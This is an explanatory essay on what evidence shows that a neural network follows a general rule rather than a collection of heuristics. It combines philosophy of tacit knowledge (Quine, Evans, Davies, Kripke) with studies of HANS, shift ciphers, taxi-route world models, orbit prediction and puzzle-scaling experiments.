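# What evidence shows that a neural network implements a rule rather than a collection of heuristics

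## What it means for a network to follow a rule

A neural network, such as a large language model, is a computer program that learns its abilities from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Nobody therefore knows at the outset how a trained network arrives at its answers. It may have learned a general procedure, such as adding numbers column by column, or many narrow patterns that together happen to cover the cases people tried. Philosophers and linguists debated a similar question about human speakers and their grammar long before language models existed, and some of their distinctions apply to networks too.

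Two systems can give identical answers for different reasons. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If all the cats have pointed ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, a perfect score is equally consistent with a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two, because the ear rule would label it a dog and the pupil rule would label it a cat. But even the rule that passed this test would only describe the network's behavior, and another network could behave identically while working differently inside.

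### Weights, activations and circuits

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. *a* is the unit's activation, which it passes on to the next layer. During training, a separate procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many such steps, training stops and the weights stay fixed, while the activations are different for every input. A large language model is a network that has learned in this way to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token,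 which may be only part of a word). It usually has billions of weights.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is hypothesized to carry out one task. For example, a model that writes "the keys are" rather than "the keys is" might contain a circuit that finds the subject of the sentence, detects that it is plural and selects the matching verb. Nothing in the weights labels such a circuit. In older symbolic programs such as Cyc, which draws on hand-written statements about the world, a programmer could read the rules directly. In a network, as Budding points out, a single unit does not generally correspond to a single rule, because what the network has learned is spread across many units.

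A *rule* is a compact procedure whose parts each do the same job in every case they apply to. Column addition is a rule, for example. The step that carries a one does the same thing in 17 + 25 as in 58 + 36. Column addition is also an *algorithm* because it has several ordered steps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) gives a simpler example from English, the schema that forms a progressive by adding *-ing* to the stem of any verb. This schema is a relation between variables, like an equation in algebra, and it works even on a verb the speaker has just encountered.

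A *heuristic* is a condition-and-response pattern that helps on some inputs and need not share any steps with other heuristics. Budding recounts a well-known example that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019. An image classifier labelled pictures of horses correctly by relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the problem did not show up in the test scores. In a *bag of heuristics*, many such patterns each push for or against an answer and their contributions add up, with no single procedure behind them. For example, pointed ears count somewhat towards "cat", a collar counts somewhat towards "dog", and the larger total wins. A *lookup table* stores a separate answer for each input, like a printed table of tide times.

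Any of these can produce the same outputs on a given test. A widely used way to describe the difference is the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits and carry to the next column, work in binary, or even use Roman numerals. At the implementation level, it might consist of gears or silicon. A claim that a network implements a rule is about the algorithmic level. The observation that the register always prints the right total is about the computational level, and it is consistent with several algorithms.

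### Fitting and guiding

The classic statement of the problem comes from a dispute about human grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, a traditional one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that the two were "extensionally equivalent," meaning that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of strings as well-formed English sentences, though he admitted that the real grammars differ at some points. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, but they all end up sounding alike.

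Both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it accurately, but each *guides* the behaviour of only half of them, because a rule guides behaviour only by helping to cause it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers but guide none of it. For Quine, a rule guides a person only if the person knows the rule and can state it, and by that standard no rule could guide a network that sorts photographs. Noam Chomsky, whom Quine was criticising, took the intermediate position that native speakers implicitly have one grammar in mind rather than other, equivalent ones, although they cannot say which. The claim that a trained network implements a particular rule is much like Chomsky's, because it requires more than that the rule fit the network's behaviour but doesn't require the network to be able to state the rule.

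Quine did not dismiss the intermediate position as nonsense, but he asked what evidence could decide between two equivalent sets of rules. Speakers' judgements about which strings are well-formed could not, since the two sets agree on those by definition. The evidence would have to involve some further disposition, perhaps a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences, and not others. Asking the speakers would not help. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, while the other divides it into *A* and *BC*. An investigator who asks native speakers which parts are the real ones is asking the very question whose meaning is in doubt.

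Quine pointed out that Chomsky's doctrine has content only where two quite different and comparably manageable grammars cover the same sentences. If every rival to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could go on choosing the simplest grammar that fits, as they always had, and the doctrine would add nothing. Quine thought that such pairs of grammars very likely exist, because mathematicians are used to finding different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems.

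His demand seems fair, though he considered only what speakers do and accept in observable circumstances. People who study a network can also look at what happens between the question and the answer. Over the next two decades, philosophers worked out a reply that centred on this intermediate process.

### Rules as causal structure

In *Reply* (1981), a contribution to a volume on Wittgenstein, Gareth Evans discussed a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences like "John is bald". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has twenty-one axioms: ten specify whom the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one specifies how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories give the same hundred meanings, which leaves open which of them a speaker tacitly knows.

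Evans took the question to be about causes. As Wright (1986) describes the proposal in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, a speaker has tacit knowledge of the compositional theory if the speaker has twenty underlying states, one for each word. Two of these states help explain the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each state helps explain the responses to ten sentences. A speaker who fits the list theory instead has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. Two kinds of observation can help tell these cases apart without a full account of the brain. The first is whether people learning the language understand a sentence they have never heard once they have met its words in other sentences. The second is whether, when people lose one sentence through illness or forgetting, they tend to lose the others that share a word with it at the same time.

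Martin Davies developed the idea in a 1987 article in the journal *Mind*, and Heal (1994) called the result the best account of tacit knowledge then available. In a later formulation, which Budding quotes, Davies calls a system *causally systematic* with respect to a pattern if some component of the system is a "causal common factor" in all the transitions from input to output that share the pattern. On this account, a system has the rule if the causes of its behaviour have the rule's structure.

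Davies illustrates the test with two systems that read three-letter strings aloud. Each of the three places can hold any of five letters, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. The first system, Syst, contains fifteen letter-to-sound rules, one for each letter in each place. To read "bad", it applies the rules for *b* in first place, *a* in the middle and *d* at the end, then joins the three sounds. The second system, List, stores all 125 pronunciations and looks up the one for "bad". The two systems pronounce every string identically.

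Damage affects Syst and List differently. If Syst loses its rule for *a* in the middle, it fails on all 25 strings with *a* in the middle. If it also loses the rule for *b* in first place, it fails on 45 strings (25 and 25, less the five that contain both letters in those positions). Syst cannot lose "bad" alone by losing a rule, because each of the three rules it uses for "bad" also applies to 24 other strings. List can lose "bad" alone by losing one entry. List could also lose exactly the 25 strings with *a* in the middle, but this would be extraordinarily unlikely if entries vanished at random, because there are roughly 10²⁶ ways to lose 25 entries out of 125 and only fifteen of them match the loss of a single letter rule.

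The two systems also respond differently to correction. Suppose a teacher corrects the pronunciation of "bad" so that the *a* becomes long. If Syst incorporates the correction by revising its rule for *a*, its pronunciation of the other 24 strings with *a* in the middle changes too. List changes one entry and pronounces the other 24 as before until someone corrects each one. Five well-chosen strings contain all fifteen combinations of letter and place, so a learner who can work out which sound belongs to which letter could learn the remaining 120 from those five, whereas List needs all 125.

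Davies wanted evidence of revision as well as loss because he had described a lookup table that would fail in the same pattern as a set of rules, for reasons unrelated to what the table stores. Revision can also distinguish theories that are more alike than Syst and List. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on this literature, describes a third theory of Evans's toy language that builds the combining of names with predicates into each of the ten predicate axioms. It has twenty axioms, while Syst has twenty-one because it has a separate axiom for combining. A speaker who used Syst could change all hundred sentences in one step by revising that axiom, while a speaker who used the third theory would have to make ten separate changes.

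Not everyone accepts that this amounts to *knowing* a rule. Evans himself distinguished tacit knowledge from belief, and Wright illustrates the distinction with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat can only keep away from the food, whereas a person who believed the food was poisonous could also use that belief to protect a child or harm an enemy. Tacit knowledge of grammar is similarly limited. It serves only speaking and understanding, and does not combine with the speaker's other beliefs to produce new ones. The 2020 essay concludes that tacit knowledge is not a form of knowledge.

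Wright raises a different objection. He grants that facts about how speakers acquire and lose sentences would be highly significant, but asks why they should favour a theory of word meanings over the bare list of a hundred sentence meanings plus a causal claim, for example that one brain state contributes to every sentence containing a certain name. This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters little for networks because the causal claim is the one at issue. To say that a network implements a rule is to say that the same component does the same job across the cases the rule covers. This does not imply that the network believes the rule or could use it for anything else.

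### The quus problem

A puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein, appears to threaten the whole enterprise. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that in the past this person used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

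*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done is consistent with both quus and plus. The sceptic says that if "plus" is to keep its past meaning, the right answer is 5.

The part of this problem that concerns evidence applies directly to networks, because no finite set of test results singles out one function. A network that answers 125 is not computing this particular quus, but it may be computing a version that departs from addition at a thousand or a billion, and testing larger numbers only rules out lower thresholds. Inspecting the mechanism can provide better evidence, because quus requires a step that addition does not. That step checks the size of the numbers and switches to a different answer. If an investigator traces how a network produces its sums and finds the same carrying step in every column and no size check anywhere,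 that is good evidence against quus, even for numbers nobody has tried.

Kripke's sceptic would not be persuaded, because the sceptic already grants access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour and asks which of those facts makes it the case that the person meant plus. Kripke considers several candidates and rejects them all. Dispositions to give certain answers don't cover every case, since some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add, and a new version of quus can differ from addition for those numbers. Kripke also held that meaning concerns what a person ought to say, whereas a disposition concerns what the person will say. A machine that embodies addition does not satisfy the sceptic either. Nor does simplicity, which may help someone choose between two hypotheses but does not explain what would make either one true. Most commentators treat the puzzle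 as one about what meaning consists in, but they differ on how far it also concerns a speaker's justification for an answer.

The two parts are easy to separate in a network that correctly adds numbers of up to twenty digits but produces garbage for longer ones. Experiments can establish where it fails and may reveal why, perhaps because a component that tracks position has reached its capacity. Whether the garbage is a mistake in addition or the correct value of some unusual function depends on the standard used to judge the network, and if Kripke is right, no fact about its weights will supply that standard. Experiments can still test whether the network follows a rule in the sense of a compact procedure with reusable parts, since researchers can find out whether it has the carrying step without first deciding what "plus" means for the network.

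### Why the contrast comes in degrees

Syst and List are pure cases, and a trained network may be neither. A system halfway between them could store 25 sounds for two-letter openings such as "ba" and five more for the final letters. It would read all 125 strings correctly, as Syst and List do.

| System | Stored items | Strings lost with one item | Changes needed to give one first letter a new sound |
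|---|---|---|---|
| Syst | 15 | 25 | 1 |
| Halfway system | 30 | 5 (an opening) or 25 (a final letter) | 5 |
| List | 125 | 1 | 25 |

The halfway system plainly follows a rule for last letters. For first letters it uses a small table, though each entry still serves five strings. Davies's definition can describe this mixed case because it defines a system as causally systematic *with respect to a pattern*. The halfway system is systematic with respect to last letters but not first letters. We can therefore only answer whether a network "uses rules" once we specify which rule we mean.

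Exceptions also make the contrast less clear. Syst would clearly still have the rules if it had one extra entry that overrode them for a single irregular string, but with a hundred such entries the rules would determine hardly any of its outputs. A rule may also have a limited range. A procedure that treats every column of a three-digit sum alike is still column addition within those three columns, even though it has no fourth. So a wrong answer outside the range does not show that there was no rule inside it.

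For a related reason, a perfect score on a small, closed set of inputs does not show whether a network follows a rule or uses a collection of heuristics, even if the test covers every possible input. If we start with a bag of heuristics that reads most of the 125 strings correctly and add another for each error, the bag will eventually read all of them correctly. If we continue until each heuristic handles a single string, the bag becomes List.

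Syst differs from a bag of fifteen heuristics because one procedure uses all fifteen of its letter rules, even though each rule applies to only a fifth of the strings. Exactly three rules apply to each string, one for each place, and each rule supplies the same sound in the same position whatever its neighbours are. In a bag, several heuristics may affect the same part of the answer, and the mixture that produces a correct total can change each time. A network can fall between these two kinds of organisation, and two careful investigators could describe the same network differently because one looked at single components and the other at how they combine.

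Davies denied that networks could have tacit knowledge, because his account requires that all inputs of one type share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "coffee" wherever the word occurs. In a network with distributed representations, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units. The pattern for "coffee" may differ somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and there may be no single pattern common to every use. Budding replies that modern language models map words with similar meanings to nearby points in a high-dimensional space, and that nearness may be enough to send similar inputs to a shared mechanism. This is plausible, but it turns a yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree, since both the nearness of points and the overlap between mechanisms can vary. Budding acknowledges that it is hard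 to confirm that two inputs take identical routes through a model, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that alter the model's internals.

Shared representations also make success on new material harder to interpret. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?* (1999), the psychologists McClelland and Plaut disputed the idea that infants who recognise a familiar pattern in unfamiliar sounds must be using rules like Marcus's. A network learns by adjusting the weights between particular units, so a new input can benefit from past learning only if it activates some of the same units. McClelland and Plaut argued that this overlap can arise in how the network represents the inputs internally, whereas critics had inferred that the new input must itself resemble the old ones. A system without any explicit rule could therefore generalise to inputs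 that look new to an observer, so the observer would need to know how the system represents those inputs before drawing a conclusion from its success.

Researchers who argue that a network has learned a rule draw on several kinds of evidence. They test it on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from its training data. They delete or alter some of its activations while it runs and check whether the output changes as the proposed rule requires. With small networks, they sometimes read an algorithm directly from the weights. They also compare hypotheses by description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and correct its errors. A hypothesis with fifteen letter rules does much better by this measure than one that lists 125 separate pronunciations.

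## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Researchers often test networks on out-of-distribution inputs because a rule applies to new inputs, whereas a lookup table covers only the inputs it contains. But heuristics can also give correct answers to new inputs, so a correct answer is evidence against a heuristic only to the extent that the heuristic would probably have given a wrong one.

### How much a correct answer is worth

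Suppose a network has learned to pronounce most of the 125 three-letter strings that Syst and List read aloud, and a researcher tests it on ten strings that its training did not include. If the network uses letter rules, it gets each new string right with probability 0.95, allowing for occasional slips. If it uses a nearest-neighbour heuristic, which copies the pronunciation of the most similar string from training, the probability is 0.60. A network with the rules would get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a network with the heuristic would do so about 0.6% of the time (0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Ten correct answers therefore favour the rules by

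(0.95 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99 to 1.

This *likelihood ratio* measures only the new evidence. Someone who began by thinking the heuristic twenty times as probable as the rules should now think the rules about five times as probable, because 99/20 ≈ 5. Each mistake greatly reduces the ratio. Nine right answers and one wrong one favour the rules by (0.95/0.60)⁹ × (0.05/0.40), or about 8 to 1, and eight right and two wrong slightly favour the heuristic.

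Suppose the rival is a function like quus, which matches the letter rules on all ten test strings but differs from them on a string nobody tried. It predicts the ten answers as well as the rules do, so the ratio is (0.95/0.95)¹⁰ = 1. The test provides no evidence either way, and neither would a thousand more strings on which the two agree.

The calculation also assumes that the ten answers are independent. If the test strings are so alike that a network gets them all right or all wrong, they count as one observation, and the ratio falls from 99 to about 1.6.

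Even a very strange input is therefore useless as a test unless some specific rival explanation predicts a different output for it. Budding's dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils met this condition. So did the level of the video game CoinRun in which researchers moved the coin away from the spot where the agent had always found it in training.

### Sentences that a heuristic gets wrong

A well-known test of this kind uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Given "The judge was paid by the actor", a system should accept "The actor paid the judge". It could do so by working out who did what to whom, or by accepting any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. The two methods give different answers when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". This contains the same words but does not imply that the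 actor paid the judge, so only the word-matching method would still accept the second sentence.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were using this word-overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. One treats any unbroken run of words from the first sentence as following from it, and the other does the same for any complete phrase or clause. MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, gave them reason to suspect this, because it contained 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 contained a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them with a separate heuristic about the word "not".

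The researchers then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, and the heuristics give the wrong answer on half of them. They trained four networks on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test but mostly scored below 10% on the half of HANS where the heuristics fail. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

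A network that was merely confused by unusual sentences would score around 50% on these pairs, the same as guessing. A score near zero is much more informative, because a network that always accepts pairs with overlapping words would get nearly every one of them wrong. People also found HANS difficult. Paid online participants averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on the two halves, so the heuristics do not explain their mistakes.

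An ordinary test can miss this difference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which picks the answer. The 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's ordinary test, but between 0% and 66% on the subject-object swaps in HANS.

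According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues showed in 2022 that the weights of networks that did well on HANS and the weights of those that failed lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low error with higher error between them. This suggests that the networks learned two distinct solutions rather than one solution whose success varied by chance. Still, even the best of the 100 networks scored only 66%, which is not far above guessing, so it probably didn't have a dependable rule about subjects and objects.

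A high score on HANS would not show that a network had learned a rule. McCoy and colleagues also retrained their four networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built on the same templates as HANS, and most of the failures disappeared. The networks could have learned either some grammar or just the templates from the extra pairs. To find out which, the researchers left some templates out of the extra training and tested the networks on those. BERT did well on some of them, including sentences that open with an adverb such as "certainly". But when the right answer for every passive sentence in the extra training was "no", BERT scored 0% on passive sentences for which it was "yes". BERT had probably learned a new heuristic, which was to answer "no" whenever the first sentence is passive.

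Success on unfamiliar inputs is hard to interpret. A network may succeed because its training was broader than the tester realised, or because it has enough heuristics to cover the new cases. The researchers who used HANS knew exactly what was in the training data and could remove parts of it. Developers of large commercial models rarely disclose what they trained on, so outsiders need another way to judge which problems resemble a model's training data.

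### Ciphers that people rarely use

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns "CAT" into "FDW". The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some shifts far more than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, while tutorials tend to use 1 or 3. A network that has learned the general procedure should decode any shift, whereas one that has learned only familiar cases should do well only on the popular shifts.

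*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three popular shifts and less than 3% on every other shift. These results are hard to reconcile with a general procedure, because a model that can count one place and three places along the alphabet should also be able to count two.

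The researchers also varied how probable the hidden message was as English. This does not affect the procedure, which handles each letter separately. Yet GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its wrong answers were often fluent. When the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" and the shift was 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

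GPT-4 had to answer immediately in those tests. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had it write out its work one letter at a time, and worked out beforehand what four kinds of process would look like:

- An exact procedure would score 100% on every shift.
- A procedure with occasional slips would do worse as the number of steps rose.
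- Memory of familiar ciphers would produce a peak at 13.
- A process that leans towards likely answers would do better on common words than on nonsense.

GPT-4's average accuracy rose to 32%, and its results showed all of the last three patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This makes sense if the model sometimes decoded by moving letters forward, since moving one place forward undoes a shift of 25. A shift of *k* would then take *k* or 26 − *k* steps, whichever is smaller. A shift of 13 should therefore be the hardest, but accuracy jumped at 13. The probability of the answer also affected accuracy, which ranged from 26% to 70%.

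The results best fit a mixture of an unreliable procedure, memorised cases and a bias towards plausible English. A few small heuristics would also produce the falling curve if each moved a letter one place and the network could chain only so many of them. But "rule" here means a step that does the same job every time, repeated as often as the shift requires, so the limit on chaining would only restrict which shifts the rule covers.

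The effect shrank in later models but did not vanish at once. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 did about equally well on shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were probable, but better on 13 when they were not. Even where its accuracy on the two shifts was nearly identical, it wrote far more reasoning for 12, the rarer shift. The accuracy scores did not reveal this difference because they were near their ceiling.

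By 2026 the gap between popular and rare cipher shifts had largely closed. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper about getting models to write better instructions for themselves, tested eighteen models on all 25 shifts. When asked only to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored about 80% overall, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting. A model that could decode only the three popular shifts would score at most 12%. Since o3-mini dates from January 2025 and later models are much stronger, ciphers this simple probably no longer reveal much about the best systems.

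These scores show that such models know more than the popular shifts, but they do not show where the procedure is located. A model like o3-mini decodes a message over many passes through the network and writes down intermediate results, so the procedure may be in the written steps rather than in a circuit that does the whole decoding.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

If a world is small enough, researchers can write down the correct rule in full and check a network against it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with a map of Manhattan that has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They converted each taxi trip into an origin, a destination and a sequence of turns, such as "east, north, north", and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. Some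 networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random wandering.

The networks scored well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest. But legal turns are weak evidence, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

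The researchers therefore looked further ahead than one turn. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, a network with a map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of trips that stayed valid.

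| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver with a map can continue after a detour just by knowing the new location. The two networks trained on shortest paths evidently depended on staying on the kind of route they had seen in training. The third network was far more robust, but Vafa and colleagues doubted that it had a good map either. The map they drew from its routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from these looked much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's errors were not just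 random mistakes by a system with the right map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the same network trained on wandering routes and came to the opposite conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy, and the network also represented which streets connected the intersections. But its representation of the taxi's position sometimes weakened, and similar representations of other intersections interfered with it. The network would then propose a turn that was legal at another intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. These errors are not spread randomly over a route, which may be why the random errors produced a better-looking map.

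This happened mostly on trips unlike those in training. The start and goal were typically 32 moves apart in the original test, but typically 9 apart in training. Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of test trips with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Faulty position tracking therefore accounts for many of the errors, though more than a quarter of the severe detour trips still failed.

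The networks trained on shortest paths still do poorly in the reanalysis. Vafa and colleagues had tested one of them with detours. In that network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's location for only 12.7% of intersections, and the network completed none of the severe detour trips. One of these networks fails because it lacks a usable map and the other because it loses its place, a difference that was not visible from the routes alone.

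The network's depth and the choice of test trips also affect the result. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, got substantially better results on the taxi task with 48 layers, where the smaller of the original networks had 12. Tracking a position requires many sequential steps, which extra layers provide. They also limited the test to trips no longer than those in training, so that a failure to plan a long trip would not be mistaken for a gap in the learned map.

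### Orbits and Newton's law

The taxi networks had to learn a map, but many scientific rules are equations. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Both accounts predict the path of a single planet around a star extremely well, so accurate predictions of new orbits can't show which one a network has learned. To find out, a researcher must test it on a task other than predicting orbits.

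Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (*R*² > 0.9999). They then briefly trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which should take only a few examples if the network had learned Newton's law. Finally, they used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the law implied by the network's answers.

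The network's force predictions were poor, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law.

To check that the method could work, they also gave a comparison system the true masses and positions, and the program recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. But the comparison system was a nearest-neighbour heuristic, which based each answer on the two most similar cases among its examples. So the method can show that a system's answers conform to Newton's law without showing that the system computes anything like *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². Quine made the same distinction for grammars, between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it.

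Failing the test is also ambiguous. Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Yet language models of this kind can state Newton's law when asked, so they had the law available in some form but did not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

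Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, and it must learn from examples which bins lie next to each other. It learned this only partly, and when Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its representations of the tokens, they got an *R*² of only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can't compute a distance accurately, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

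Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not snowball. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law needs only two. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, *GM* is the strength of the star's pull and Δ*t* is a short time step, then approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³ × (Δ*t*)².

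The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Networks given only two past positions represented the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). Networks given 100 past positions represented the force less precisely (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from them almost perfectly (about 0.998). These networks also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

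This undermines the inference from "did not learn Newton's law" to "learned a bag of heuristics". Fitting an ellipse and continuing along it is a compact procedure that works the same way for every orbit, so it is also a rule, though not the one the researchers had in mind. Liu and colleagues compare it to memorising the training data, which is rather harsh. Their evidence also comes from probes, which can show that a network represents the force or the ellipse but not that it uses either one to make its predictions. Their setup was also simpler than the original, with a single time step where Vafa and colleagues had used two.

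### Competence and performance

The taxi and orbit disputes both involve Chomsky's distinction between a human speaker's *competence*, the grammar the speaker has, and *performance*, what the speaker manages to do with it. Someone who knows English perfectly well may still lose track of a long sentence with several nested clauses. The mistake comes from limited memory and does not show that the person's grammar covers only sentences up to a certain length.

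A network can fail at a task even when it can carry out the operation the task requires. GPT-4 decoded shifted letters badly even when it wrote out the steps, but Prabhakar and colleagues found that it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers. It could evidently do the shifting, and something about letters interfered. In the *Strategy-Induct* experiments, o3-mini's score on shift ciphers fell from 98.4% to 24.6% when the prompt had it formulate a strategy first, mainly because it stopped giving its answers in the required format. Researchers have also corrected a language model's wrong sums by transferring activations into it from another run, which suggests that some arithmetic failures have a similar explanation.

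The best-known argument over such limits began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues tested language models on puzzles that they could make steadily larger, for example by adding disks, blocks or checkers. They compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that long reasoning delays the collapse but does not remove the underlying limitation.

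Within weeks, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Long solutions ran into limits on how much the models could write. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and the automatic scoring counted failure to find one as an error. The reply also pointed out that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one.

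In the Tower of Hanoi, a network's accuracy can collapse as the solution gets longer, even if its rule and its error rate per move stay the same. A player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If a network follows the correct rule but gets one move in 10,000 wrong, it will solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90) but the fifteen-disk puzzle only about 4% of the time (0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 0.04). And if each move takes ten tokens to write, the fifteen-disk solution needs more than 300,000 tokens, which was beyond the output limits of most models in 2025.

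The reply shows that the collapse is only weak evidence against a rule, though it isn't evidence for one either, since heuristics that worked on small puzzles would also fail on large ones. The reply suggests letting models express a solution in more than one way. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves, which removes the problem of length. But the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model might reproduce it from memory. A puzzle with altered rules would be a better test, provided someone first checked that it had a solution.

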